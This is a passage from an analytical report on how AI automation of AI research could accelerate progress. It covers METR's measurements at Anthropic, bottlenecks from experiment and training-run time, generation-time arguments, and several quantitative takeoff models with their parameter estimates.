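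People's returns to effort hardly fell during the same contest. A 1 percent gain took about as much work when training lasted three minutes as when it lasted a minute and a half. This corresponds to a φ of about 1 in the research equation, which means that ideas don't get harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The contributors thought that good ideas were getting rarer but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to make up for it.

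The steady pace is more impressive because later ideas were harder to find. An April 2026 study of the contest, listed in METR's *Notes*, classified human and AI contributions by the source of their ideas. Early contributors mostly copied known techniques, while later ones increasingly had to invent their own. METR estimates that an invented change takes about eight times as much effort per 1 percent gain as a copied one.

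The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has also argued that adding agents brings growing losses. The newer models in METR's study fit this only loosely. Each doubling of their budget brought roughly the same gain, even into the thousands of dollars, so returns diminished but did not stop abruptly. If the apple-picking model is right, a better AI model can reach new kinds of improvement, so the returns to inference recover with each generation. The best split between K and E would then shift towards AI researchers when a new model arrives and back towards experiments as its easy gains run out.

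### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Autonomous agents had little effect on NanoGPT, but at a frontier company they work with skilled people on a far wider range of problems. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the most detailed outside look at their effect in that setting. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

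The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of the speedup, which also draws on evidence it couldn't publish, is a factor of around 2, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

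METR gives two possible explanations for why its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get nearly everything right.

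METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration applies only to the current pace, since other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The AI systems mostly help people and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

METR found that faster growth in training compute, T, did not cause the acceleration, but this doesn't settle whether research compute, E, grew faster. Tadepalli addresses this question by arguing that Anthropic had every reason to give its more productive researchers more compute. Anthropic may have spent more on R&D compute in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. Even allowing for higher prices, it is hard to believe that experiments got none of the increase.

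Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. According to METR, the withheld evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. The check would not have separated K from E, but it might have given outsiders their first information about the company's internal allocation.

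Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. One of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

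### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes 4 to 9 times as much research labour. Capabilities depend on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency times training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic efficiency has to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. Labour is only one input to algorithmic efficiency, so if labour and experiments matter equally and experiments don't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of that factor. The range of 4 to 9 allows for uncertainty about how much algorithmic progress has to accelerate.

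Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms. By the same calculation, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast for total progress to double if compute growth stayed the same.

| Assumption | Labour speed-up needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Exponent of 0.7 on labour | 3.7× |
| Exponent of 0.55 on labour | 5.3× |
| Exponent of 0.3 on labour | 21× |
| Experiment compute rises in step with labour | 2.5× |

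In the first three rows, experiment compute follows its previous trajectory. In the last row, both inputs rise by the same factor, so the exponents no longer affect the result.

Cotra adds that the required speed-up grows over time, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner while, she assumes, the human workforce still grows at about its old rate. She therefore estimates that the required speed-up today is about 10, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

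If the staff are right about their speed-up, labour can't be very effective on its own. A 12-fold speed-up with an exponent of 0.55 would make overall progress almost three times as fast, but the measured factor is 1.9. Matching that would require an exponent of about 0.34, close to the third that Ho and Whitfill's figures imply. Accounting for the growing difficulty of finding ideas would raise this estimate, and accounting for any extra compute for experiments would lower it. The staff may also be overestimating their speed-up, as people often do when they report on their own productivity.

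Another estimate uses code output rather than self-reported productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), argues that this implies coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as fast. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas production function, the speed-up is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If the other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers would have had little reason to produce more than twice as much code.

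The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. People tend to write more code when it takes less effort, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. Under Greenblatt's assumptions, a 2.8-fold speed-up would raise the pace of overall progress by about half, so the code figures are consistent with a real acceleration, but a smaller one than METR found for the autumn.

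### Bigger models and new methods as rival explanations

Capabilities can also jump for reasons unrelated to AI labour. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Mythos Preview was larger than Anthropic's earlier models, and a bigger training run raises capabilities even without new discoveries. Human researchers may also have made unusually fast progress in the preceding months. The leap therefore does not necessarily mean that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

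At the time, AI assistance was probably too weak to explain the leap. In the company's survey, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, but Greenblatt's best guess was that AI made them work about 1.55 times as fast. By his formula, that speeds up overall progress by only 18 percent. Mythos Preview was also built with help from earlier, weaker AI systems, which should have contributed even less.

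A larger training run produces a one-off jump in capabilities, whereas a lasting increase in research effort speeds up progress. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal model scores METR examined rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview with the same rate of progress before and after, because the scores kept climbing at the faster pace. Including the latest scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. He notes that Anthropic's public models alone could still support the single-jump explanation.

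New training methods are a more serious rival explanation, since they can speed up progress for years. Epoch AI found that reasoning models follow a steeper trend than earlier models did. People developed reasoning training with little help from AI, and companies then used rapidly growing amounts of compute for it. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before the first reasoning models, so it mixes the slower progress before them with the faster progress after. Part of the measured acceleration could be a delayed effect of reasoning training, and METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

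### Whether compute is already the limit

Anthropic's pace of progress doubled as it added many agents, which should not have happened if compute were already a hard limit. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration over the next year. On NanoGPT, the agents had more chips than they could use well.

None of this evidence shows what would happen if compute were fixed, because OpenAI and Anthropic added agents while their chip stocks were growing several-fold a year. Neither has published how much of the added compute went to experiments. OpenAI calls compute a gating factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. If Tadepalli is right that extra research compute accounts for a large part of Anthropic's acceleration, the same agents would have achieved much less with a fixed number of chips. He concludes that this favours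 regulation that restricts R&D compute.

The split of research compute between AI agents and experiments could give an early warning. While agents are still replacing human work, their share should rise whatever σ is. Later, when AI does most of the research, a falling share would suggest that σ is below 1 and that experiments are becoming the scarce input, provided that agents were getting cheaper to run faster than experiments were. A share that levelled off would fit the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1). OpenAI and Anthropic already track their use of agents closely enough to publish this share every quarter.

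## How long experiments and training runs take

A company can have more chips than it needs and still have to wait for results. Suppose it wants to run 100 unrelated one-week experiments and has enough chips to run ten at a time. The experiments would take ten weeks, and ten times as many chips would cut that to one. But if the company needs the result of each experiment to design the next, a series of ten takes ten weeks however many chips it has.

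During a training run, a model learns through a long series of updates, which must happen in order because each one starts from the weights the previous one produced. Splitting each update across more chips shortens the run, but only until each chip's share of the work is too small for further splitting to help.

### One research cycle

The table breaks a research cycle into steps with invented durations and shows what happens if AI makes every step except the run 10 times faster.

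| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design the experiment | 3 | 0.3 |
| Write the code | 6 | 0.6 |
| Run the experiment | 7 | 7 |
| Analyse the results | 4 | 0.4 |
| Whole cycle | 20 | 8.3 |

The cycle becomes only 2.4 times as fast. Computer scientists know this effect as Amdahl's law, which Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies to science. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times as fast, then

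speed-up = 1/(1 − f + f/S)

Here f is 13/20, or 0.65. Even with infinitely fast AI the run would still take 7 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 2.9.

The AI systems doing the research improve mostly when the company trains a new model using what it has learned. If a 90-day training run follows ten consecutive cycles, AI cuts the total from 290 days to 173, making the whole loop only 1.7 times as fast. In practice, companies keep experimenting while a large model trains, so the training run adds less delay than this example suggests.

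Amdahl's law assumes that the company keeps working as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, expect it to reorganise. They guess that AI that made coding about 100 times as fast would make research only about 5 times as fast, because teams would still have to wait for runs and decide what to try next. Much of the gain would come from concentrating chips on the best project. At present, a team that got all of the company's chips instead of a fifth would go perhaps 1.5 times as fast, since the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. With near-instant coding, the extra chips would make the team about 5 times as fast.

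The cycle in the table behaves similarly. Five times the chips would cut the run from 7 days to 1.4, if the work divides perfectly. The whole cycle would then shrink from 20 days to 14.4 without AI, a speed-up of 1.4, and from 8.3 days to 2.7 with AI, a speed-up of 3.1. The other teams would have no chips in the meantime, so the company would be running fewer experiments at once to finish one sooner. Kokotajlo and Lifland call their fivefold figure a guess, and they have since replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Model.

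### A simulation of research teams

*Pseudocode for the model* documents takeoff_modeling_v2, an unfinished simulation that follows individual experiments from design to analysis. It starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. For each one, it randomly draws how many weeks the experiment design, software design, programming, run and analysis take, how much compute the experiment needs, and the factor by which it should raise algorithmic efficiency (A).

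Ten research teams represent a company. A team picks an experiment, prepares it and starts the run. It can prepare another while it waits, with at most three running at once. When a run ends, the team analyses it and A rises by the experiment's factor. The resulting rise in effective compute speeds up every stage except the run, on a schedule the developers set by hand.

Suppose a company has ten teams, each of which can run three experiments at once. At first, the teams' own work takes up much of the time. Once AI has made that work fast, each team starts three experiments almost immediately and then has to wait for one to finish before starting another. With at most 30 experiments running and an average run of four weeks, the company can't finish more than 7.5 experiments a week, however fast its AI systems are.

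Better monitoring can still raise the pace by shortening the wait for each run. If it halved the wait, the maximum would be 15 experiments a week. Teams can also choose better experiments. A team with a "taste" of 10 draws ten experiments at random and runs the one with the highest expected gain per week of the team's own work. That ratio ignores run time, which the documentation says isn't ideal. The omission matters most late in a takeoff, when teams spend nearly the whole cycle waiting and should favour short runs.

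Only the cap of three runs per team limits progress in this simulation. Each experiment has a compute requirement, but none of the documented steps use it, so chips are not a constraint and 30 enormous runs are as feasible as 30 tiny ones. The developers note that the cap should probably rise over time. If it rose as fast as research labour, the number of finished experiments would have no ceiling. The simulation also makes progress easier by never requiring one experiment in the pool to wait for another's result.

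### Generation time

Many takeoff models leave out the time that experiments and training runs take. In the research equation, a better algorithm adds to research effort as soon as someone finds it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out what changes when feedback takes time. He uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to get from an AI system to the improved system it helps to build, borrowing the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

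If AI does all the research and φ + λ is above 1, A in the research equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. The usual view is that the equation fits only for a while.

A fixed generation time removes the asymptote. Suppose A starts at 2 and each three-month generation squares it. A is 65,536 after one year and about 10^77 after two, but it is finite on every date, because only a finite number of generations have passed and each added a finite amount. The growth is still faster than any exponential, since the doubling time halves with each generation.

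Among equations without a delay, growth that outpaces every exponential but has no asymptote is a curiosity. One example is

dA/dt = A·ln(A)

If dA/dt = A ln(A), then x = ln(A) satisfies dx/dt = x. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows as an exponential of an exponential and never reaches infinity in finite time. Only a narrow family of equations produces growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every point in time. But if every trip round the loop takes some minimum time, all faster-than-exponential growth stays finite in this way.

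An asymptote is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and quickly. If τ_n is the length of the nth generation, Ord proves that A reaches infinity on a finite date exactly when

- the sum τ_1 + τ_2 + τ_3 + … is finite, and
- A grows without limit as the generations go by.

If each generation takes half as long as the last, starting at 12 months, infinitely many fit into two years. A then has a vertical asymptote at two years, even if each generation adds only a fixed amount to it. If the nth generation instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the generations still shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. A thousand of them take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4. In this case A has no vertical asymptote, even if each generation multiplies it by a huge factor.

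Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines may take decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffolding within seconds, but that changes so little of the system that the gains would probably run out soon. If generation time reaches a minimum while each generation still improves A by a constant percentage, A then grows exponentially, at a faster rate than before. With a 50 percent gain per generation, cutting the generation time from 12 months to one raises annual growth from 1.5-fold to about 130-fold, where it stays until A approaches some other limit.

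The lack of an asymptote is therefore not very reassuring, because, as Ord points out, even a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. He suggests that governments might require frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) also lists the time between generations among the conditions for sustained acceleration.

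Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add a delay to the research equation. A new algorithm immediately makes further ideas harder to find, but it helps the AI researchers only after the company deploys it. They prove that any fixed delay rules out the asymptote, whatever the return to research, r. Their example uses an r of 1.386 and a starting pace at which A would double in 4.5 months. Without a delay, A reaches infinity after about 17 months. With a three-month delay, solving their equation step by step gives only about a tenfold rise in A over the same period.

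Growth still becomes extreme later on. In the long run, the logarithm of A doubles every

delay × ln(2)/ln(r)

which is 6.4 months here. If A has risen 100-fold, it will have risen roughly 10,000-fold 6.4 months later and 100-million-fold after another 6.4. Halving the delay would halve these intervals.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows why adding resources can't make up for slow development cycles. He defines a reproduction number, which compares how much an improvement contributes to later research with how much harder further progress has become. An extra gain can multiply by at most this number per cycle, however much research a company does. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. A shorter cycle would raise that limit, but more chips or researchers would do so only if they increased the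 reproduction number.

### Shorter runs or larger models

Training time is the most obvious lower limit on the time between generations of AI researchers. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a company can use better algorithms to shorten its training runs instead of training more capable models. He is responding to the concern that a software intelligence explosion would be impossible, or at least slow, if every new generation took three months to train from scratch.

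On a fixed set of chips, physical training compute is proportional to run length, so effective compute is proportional to A times run length. The table shows the options for a company whose algorithms have become 8 times as efficient since its last 90-day run. The number of parameters follows the Chinchilla rule and grows with the square root of physical compute. All values except run length are relative to the last model.

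| Run length | Physical compute | Parameters | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 45 days | 0.5 | 0.71 | 4 |
| 22.5 days | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 11.25 days | 0.125 | 0.35 | 1 |

An 11-day run produces a model that is no more capable than the last one but has about a third of the parameters, so the company can also run nearly three times as many copies on the same chips. Keeping all the training chips busy with a much smaller model is difficult. Davidson assumes that it is possible, and warns that if it isn't, retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more.

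His best guess is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, the company must also halve its training time, which uses up a sixth doubling. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes 20 percent more software progress. Retraining matters more if the explosion would be very fast without it. If one software doubling would otherwise double the pace, the company needs two when it has to retrain.

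This argument assumes that companies have been shortening their runs all along. Davidson also modelled what happens if AI takes over research while runs are still long. The table shows how many months it takes for software to reach infinity in his model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
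| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion last two to three and a half times as long. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs already take a month or less when it begins, or improvements that need no retraining, such as better tool use, are large. The delay could be longer if companies train each new AI from scratch, because his model assumes that new training builds on what the AI has already learned.

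Software can reach infinity in these calculations only because training runs get shorter forever. Ord notes that Daniel Eth and Davidson, who discuss self-shortening training runs in their wider model of an explosion, don't claim that the shortening could go on forever. He expects training time to reach a minimum, which would end the acceleration early. The reply on retraining is therefore convincing for the first few halvings, from three months to perhaps a week or two, but it has little bearing on later ones.

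### How much research can happen at once

A company with very short runs would still have to find useful work for all its AI researchers. The research equation discounts parallel work through λ but sets no limit on it, which Trammell (2026) considers implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Improving a robot factory, for example, probably takes several rounds of finding, making and testing changes, no matter how many engineers work on it.

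Trammell therefore adds another input, parallelisation technology, which covers the means of dividing research, coordinating it and putting the results together. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project. Research then depends on whichever is scarcer:

effective research input = min(raw research input, P)

P is the largest amount of input that current tools can use at once. If a company can run a million AI researchers but can keep only 10,000 from duplicating each other's work, the other 990,000 add nothing until P rises.

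An explosion is still possible if P improves fast enough. If P keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it falls somewhat behind, the explosion is slower. If it falls far behind, automation raises the growth rate of technology without making growth accelerate indefinitely. As a rough threshold based on the research equation, if P is the scarcer input and rises by m percent for each 1 percent rise in A, progress accelerates only when m·r is above 1. With an r of 1.2, m would have to exceed 0.83.

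Past data provide almost no evidence about m because, as Trammell argues, a lack of researchers and equipment has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to coordinate them. An r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict an explosion on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 would still rule one out.

AIs doing research may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise P a great deal, but perhaps only once. However, identical copies tend to share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects developers to learn to make AI teams more varied.

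This limit resembles a shortage of chips in that extra AI researchers achieve little, but the remedies differ. When chips are scarce, buying more increases the amount of research the company can do. When P is the limit, more chips let the company run more lines of experiments in parallel, but each line takes as long as before, and the researchers may not have enough distinct ideas for the extra lines. The company needs faster chips or better ways to divide the work.

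METR's NanoGPT trial, in which the agents had chips to spare, is some evidence that the agents lacked distinct ideas. Trammell proposes testing this directly by having larger and larger groups of agents work on the same contest for a fixed period. Researchers would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and measure how far better coordination tools raise that size. They could also repeat the test with twice the chips. If that alone made the larger groups productive, the agents had been short of compute.

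## Takeoff models that hold compute fixed

Without results from such tests, forecasters estimating the speed of a takeoff have to assume how AI researchers and chips combine to produce progress. Their simplest models hold the stock of chips fixed from the day AI takes over the research, so any later acceleration has to come from better software.

### Four questions about experiments

Two models can share the research equation and still give opposite forecasts, because their builders treat experiments differently. Four questions bring this out:

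1. Is research compute, E, a separate input? If it isn't, a hundred times as many AI researchers count as a hundred times as much research effort, F.
2. Does the compute that a useful experiment needs grow with the frontier? If it does, research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, which rises only when research compute grows faster than the final training run.
3. Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper? If they do, the same chips support more and more tests as algorithmic efficiency, A, rises.
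4. Can the stock of chips grow during the takeoff? If it can, a bottleneck may be temporary.

The causes of past algorithmic progress also depend on whether experiments must grow in scale with frontier training runs. If they must, companies may have run roughly the same number of useful experiments every year, and most of the progress came from the growing number of researchers. If small experiments are just as useful, companies have run many more of them each year, and much of the progress came from growth in compute, which stops in these takeoff models.

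### Eth and Davidson's return to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's March 2025 paper for Forethought starts at the point where AI has fully automated AI research. In the simplest version of their argument, labour is the only research input and rises in proportion to A, so progress accelerates if the return to research, r, is above 1. They estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency in a field by the growth rate of its research inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the range of Eth and Davidson's estimates as 1 to 4, which favours an explosion.

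Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that a labour-only model overstates the case for an explosion if experiments also drive progress and better software doesn't much reduce the compute they need. Holding the stock of chips fixed is conservative, though, since a company would probably buy more.

Eth and Davidson account for compute by correcting r. Growing compute has let researchers run more experiments of a given size each year, so labour wasn't the only source of past progress. But they consider a modest correction enough, because the number of near-frontier experiments has hardly grown and improvements made after pretraining depend less on large experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a much larger correction, cutting the central estimate of r from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to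 0.42 for computer vision.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Five months later, Davidson and Thomas Houlden made research compute a separate input in Forethought's simulation of an intelligence explosion. The simulation begins as in Forethought's interviews, with 30 fast-thinking AI copies replacing each human researcher, and assumes that nobody pauses the research to check its safety. It uses the Cobb-Douglas form of the research equation, with E fixed and L rising in proportion to A.

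Here A doubles with any improvement as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers running on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that A has recently doubled every three months. That is twice the rate they give for training efficiency, because a better-trained model is also a more capable researcher.

The equations give a simple rule for how long each doubling takes. Let q be the return with compute fixed, (1 − ε)·r, and let p be λ·(1 − ε), which measures how much extra parallel labour speeds up research. Then

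next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p·(1/q − 1))

The middle values are 0.5 for ε, 0.6 for λ and 0.75 for φ, so p is 0.3 and q is 1.2. At first, each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the one before. The underlying r is 2.4, far above the 0.96 that Ho and Whitfill calculated from OpenAI's growth.

Davidson and Houlden reach 1.2 through a chain of adjustments:

| Adjustment | Estimate of q afterwards |
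|---|---|
| Start from data on computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Easy ideas run out before the explosion starts | 1.2 |

The doubling in the second row relies on small machine learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The second-to-last row uses OpenAI's measurements of image recognition at a fixed level of capability. In those measurements, efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with every 9 months in Epoch AI's estimate.

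The step from 4 to 3 is where compute matters most, and it looks small beside an ε of 0.5. If researchers and experiments have both grown steadily, at rates g_L and g_E, the equations imply that the estimate should shrink by the factor

(1 − ε)/(1 − ε + ε·g_E/g_L)

With an ε of 0.5, this factor is three quarters only if useful experiments grew a third as fast as the number of researchers. If the number of useful experiments hadn't grown at all, no correction would be needed. At OpenAI, spending on compute grew about one and a half times as fast as staff. Using that ratio would reduce the 4 to about 1.6, and after the remaining steps q would be 0.62 instead of 1.2. The 0.62 is only an illustration, because OpenAI's growth rates come from a different field than the computer vision data, but it shows how much q depends on whether E counts raw compute or near-frontier experiments.

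### The first speed-up and the last improvements

The forecast includes a jump in the pace of progress on the first day of automation, when labour rises 900-fold, as well as the acceleration that follows. Davidson and Houlden estimate this jump in several ways. The five researchers whom Forethought interviewed estimated, on average, a 5-fold speed-up in overall progress, which becomes 10-fold for software if half of recent progress came from software. The same researchers' estimates for separate sources of speed-up imply a factor of 28. In AI 2027's interviews, researchers guessed that having a tenth of the compute would make them 40 percent slower, which implies a factor of 21.

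The research equation gives a speed-up of 15. Thirty times as many copies make progress only 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast, because parallel workers duplicate each other's efforts. Thinking 30 times as fast avoids this duplication and speeds up progress by another factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle value of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements. The lower value seems justified, since the interviewees had assumed growing compute.

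Software can't improve forever, so q falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at an assumed limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate this limit by comparing AI training with human learning. They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. If training the first AI to automate AI research takes 10^28, it is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. They allow for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude.

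Davidson and Houlden then guess that efficiency could improve by another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one piece per second. If brains followed the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, a smaller brain with much more data could learn the same amount with over 10,000 times less computation. Nobody knows whether brains follow that rule. The total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is also far larger than the gains they found in past data, such as a hundredfold gain for GPT-2 in three years.

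### How much progress fits into a year

The simulation draws four values at random, many times over:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return with compute fixed, q | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In 57 percent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in 18 percent at least ten years do. The figures for the same amounts of progress within four months are 41 and 12 percent. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace from compute and software together, so software alone has to make two years of its usual progress to count as one year.

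With all four inputs at their middle values, progress speeds up for only about five months, or 15 doublings. It peaks at roughly 30 percent above its first-day pace, then slows. The first year still brings about 35 doublings, or a little over four years of progress, because progress starts at eight times the recent pace. With q at 0.62 and the other inputs unchanged, progress slows from the start, and the first year brings about 12 doublings, or a year and a half of progress.

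The probability that progress accelerates at all is more sensitive to the range for q, falling from 58 percent with Davidson and Houlden's range to 28 percent if the range is centred on 0.62 with the same spread. They broadly conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as recently, but not 30 times without a new paradigm. The claim that it could easily be more than 3 times as fast relies as much on the initial speed-up as on the feedback loop.

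Allowing for retraining time barely changes the results. When full automation arrives gradually and compute keeps growing for the first five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 18 to 32 percent. But that version also starts further from the limits and uses a higher q, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of a gradual start.

Davidson and Houlden set σ at exactly 1, so their random draws never include the ceiling on research effort that a σ below 1 would bring. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ lie well above or well below 1.

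### When discoveries also stretch the chips

One objection to the dispute about σ is that a low value at any one moment doesn't rule out an explosion. The formula behind σ describes how much research a company gets from its labour and compute at one moment, but an explosion depends on how discoveries accumulate over time and make the same chips and researchers more productive.

A dynamic version lets algorithmic efficiency multiply both inputs:

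dA/dt = θ·A^φ·[(A^a·E)^ε·(A^b·L)^(1−ε)]^λ

E is now the fixed stock of chips for experiments, and L is the research labour that AI supplied at the start. The exponent a measures how much better algorithms stretch the chips, and b measures how much they add to research labour. Since E and L are constants, everything that changes on the right is a power of A, and progress accelerates if

r·(ε·a + (1 − ε)·b) > 1

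Davidson and Houlden's model is the case where a = 0 and b = 1. In the table, b stays at 1 and only a changes.

| When A doubles, the same chips run | a | r needed if ε is 0.5 | r needed if ε is two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number of experiments | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 41% more | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| Twice as many | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The objection is fair to anyone who only quotes a value of σ, but Whitfill and Wu put the static formula inside the research equation. The dynamics alone also don't remove a ceiling. If σ is below 1, the input that grows more slowly still determines the pace, so with an a of 0.5, r would have to exceed 2 even if AI labour grew much faster.

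Nobody has measured a, and estimates of b are rough. They could also fall as software approaches its limits.

### Greenblatt's even odds

Ryan Greenblatt has estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that software progress alone could cause an explosion, which he defines as effective compute rising to more than 500 times its trend, or about five extra years of algorithmic progress.

His calculation starts with algorithms that improve 3- to 4-fold a year while companies' compute grows fourfold. The number of employees roughly triples, but he counts that as only a doubling of labour at constant quality. He treats this doubling as equivalent to a 1.6-fold speed-up of existing staff, because people working in parallel duplicate effort. He supposes, based on polls and his own guesses, that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly, which implies an ε of 0.4.

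In natural-log units, with algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year, the version he accepted after a reader corrected his method is

research effort: 0.4 × 1.39 + 0.6 × 0.47 ≈ 0.84

r = 1.25 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.5

return with compute fixed: 0.6 × 1.5 ≈ 0.9

With fourfold yearly progress, the result is 0.99. Greenblatt also guesses that doubling algorithmic efficiency slightly more than doubles the supply of AI labour, which brings even the lower figure to about 0.99. It is natural to read a number so close to the threshold as even odds. Greenblatt moved to about 60 percent after Davidson argued that this understates how much gains in capability matter.

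Ho and Whitfill's figure for the same quantity is 0.32, and most of the difference comes from ε. If compute's exponent in Greenblatt's calculation were two thirds instead of 0.4, his 0.9 would fall to 0.39. A poll about how researchers would cope with a tenth of their chips therefore affects the forecast about as much as the record of algorithmic progress does. Such polls may also overstate the importance of labour, since companies presumably put most of their researchers where extra people are useful.

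Greenblatt also considers how little compute each AI researcher would have for experiments. If a company used 20 percent of its compute to run AI researchers and the rest for experiments, each researcher would have only four times as much compute for experiments as for its own thinking. He expects the compute needed for some experiments to fall as fast as the compute needed to run the researchers. These include experiments that take a fixed number of training steps on a model about as capable as the researchers. The compute needed to train models from scratch would fall more slowly, so those experiments would have to shrink relative to the frontier. He thinks this matters but wouldn't stop progress for many orders of magnitude.

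### A model without experiments

The research equation implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, like Ho and Whitfill, doubts this. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) therefore divides research into tasks. AI can do a growing share of them, and people have to do the rest.

The only compute in the model is K, which runs AI researchers, and both K and the number of people are fixed. An explosion then needs two kinds of progress. AI has to take over tasks quickly enough, because otherwise the remaining human tasks hold everything up. It also has to get cheaper to run, because otherwise the company only spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must be above 1:

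efficiency return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research labour = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

capability return = shrinkage of the human share ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research labour) ≈ 3.45

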